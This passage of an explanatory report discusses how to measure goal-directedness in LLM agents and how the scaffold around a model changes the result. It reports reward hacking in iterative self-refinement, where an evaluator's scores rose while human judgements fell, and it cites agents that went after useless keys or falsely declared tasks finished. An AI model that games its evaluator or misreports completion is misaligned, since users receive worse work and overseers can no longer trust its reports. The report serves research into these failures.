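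The study also found some evidence that a model in a plain loop plans ahead. Before the model wrote its reasoning, a second classifier could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, the next move was easier to predict, but sequences of five or more were harder.

### The objection that goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a chosen formal model fits a system, and another observer could reasonably choose a different model.

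One difficulty is specifying the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. An observer could replace the cheese or feed the mouse beforehand, but there would always be finer distinctions to test. Likewise, in the mug task, an agent that switches on the lamp while holding the mug might be aiming to examine the mug, to light the lamp or to trigger the message that ends the task.

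Other agents add a further difficulty. If two mice compete for the cheese and each watches the other, predicting one mouse requires modeling what it expects the other to do. The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the approach of Arghal and colleagues, because they studied a single model's activity and decoded positions on a grid, not the goal itself.

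One reply is to accept that the measurement is relative. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any judgement about agency depends on choices such as where to draw the system's boundary and what counts as a meaningful goal. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but observers who share a frame can agree on the speed. MacDermott and colleagues take a similar position. They describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and point out that any deterministic agent looks perfectly goal-directed when those variables are its own actions.

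Rajcic and Søgaard grant that correcting for ability could in theory deal with some of their puzzles, such as a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move. Everitt and colleagues can also reply that they don't have to discover the goal, because they write it in the prompt and define the score. However, this reply doesn't help with goals that nobody specified, which are a major concern in AI safety.

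Interventions can narrow the possibilities further. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using them to distinguish agents that merely appear to have a goal from agents with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about it. In the mug task, an experimenter could make the success message appear when the agent opens the safe. If the agent learned this and began opening the safe instead of using the lamp, it would probably be aiming at the message. Such tests could not exclude every alternative, but they could exclude the ones that matter for a particular decision.

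Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. Comparing agent designs is a relatively easy case, because the experimenter can use the same task, score and boundary for each design.

### Where the goal sits in each design

A ReAct agent gets its goal mainly from the prompt. If a user changes the instruction to "put the mug in the safe", the same program pursues a different outcome. The solved examples matter too. The models that Verma and colleagues tested mostly failed when the examples came from another type of task.

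In Reflexion and tree search, the evaluator specifies the goal as well as the prompt does. Suppose the prompt still asks the agent to examine the mug with the desklamp, but the evaluator accepts only attempts that end with the mug in the safe. A ReAct agent would behave as before because it has no evaluator. A Reflexion agent would light the lamp, receive a failure signal and write an explanation of what went wrong, even though it had done what the user asked. On later attempts it would move away from the user's request, though it might never try putting the mug in the safe if the evaluator reported only failure.

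A tree search would favour any branch that led to the safe, but only if the model proposed one. If each proposal had a 5% chance of being a step towards the safe, five proposals would include at least one such step about 23% of the time. Changing the evaluator therefore redirects the whole system, but only among the actions the model proposes. The evaluator has the same role in a system like WebDreamer, but it scores imagined outcomes.

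Repeated revision can raise an evaluator's scores without improving the work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 both revised and judged college application essays over five rounds. The judge's scores rose, while scores from human readers using the same rubric stalled and then fell. When GPT-3.5 scored the essays without seeing the earlier rounds, it roughly agreed with the humans, so the problem arose within the loop. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and also when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history.

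This system became more successful with each round by the judge's scores, but eventually less successful by the human scores. GD would differ in the same way, because R in the formula has to come from one of the two sets of scores. A system could therefore have a high GD by the evaluator's own score while moving away from what its user wants.

Training also puts some of the goal in the model's parameters. GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to go after useless keys probably came from training, and so did FoldAgent's habit of declaring tasks finished, which its training had rewarded. A new prompt or evaluator might not remove such tendencies.

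### The model or the assembled system

The program can supply persistence that the model lacks. Everitt and colleagues' test with the falling tower measures whether a model tries again on its own. In Reflexion, the program starts another attempt after a failure, whether or not the model would have done so. A model that gives up easily could therefore be part of an agent that makes 12 attempts at the same task.

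GD can change greatly depending on whether the experimenter counts the program as part of the agent. In the invented example, the agent with the reading tool has a GD of 0.33 if the experimenter tests the subtasks with the tool available. If the experimenter measures the abilities and the random baseline without the tool but the full task with it, R* is 40%, R₀ is 10% and R is 40%. GD is then 1, although the agent still chooses documents just as carelessly. A more powerful tool would raise GD above 1. Measuring the abilities, the baseline and the full task with the same program avoids this error.

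Ordinary benchmark scores also depend partly on the scaffold, the program around the model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that changing only the scaffold moved one Claude Opus model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points on a benchmark for AI assistants. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that when researchers compare the behaviour of coding agents that use different models, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the model or the scaffold.

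The model and the assembled system can therefore be goal-directed to different degrees. A company that wants to know how its agent will behave should measure the whole system. A developer who plans to move the model into another program also needs to measure the model on its own.

No study appears to have measured goal-directedness across ReAct, Reflexion and tree search. Everitt and colleagues tested models without scaffolds and suggested Tree of Thoughts as a possible extension, while Arghal and colleagues tested one model in one loop. The block tasks would be a practical place to start, because an experimenter could run the same model in each design and count both its measurements and its successes. A tree search might build several towers, use an evaluator with access to the true heights to pick the tallest, and succeed far more often than a loop. The system would then look strongly goal-directed,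 even if the model inside it still measured each block only once.
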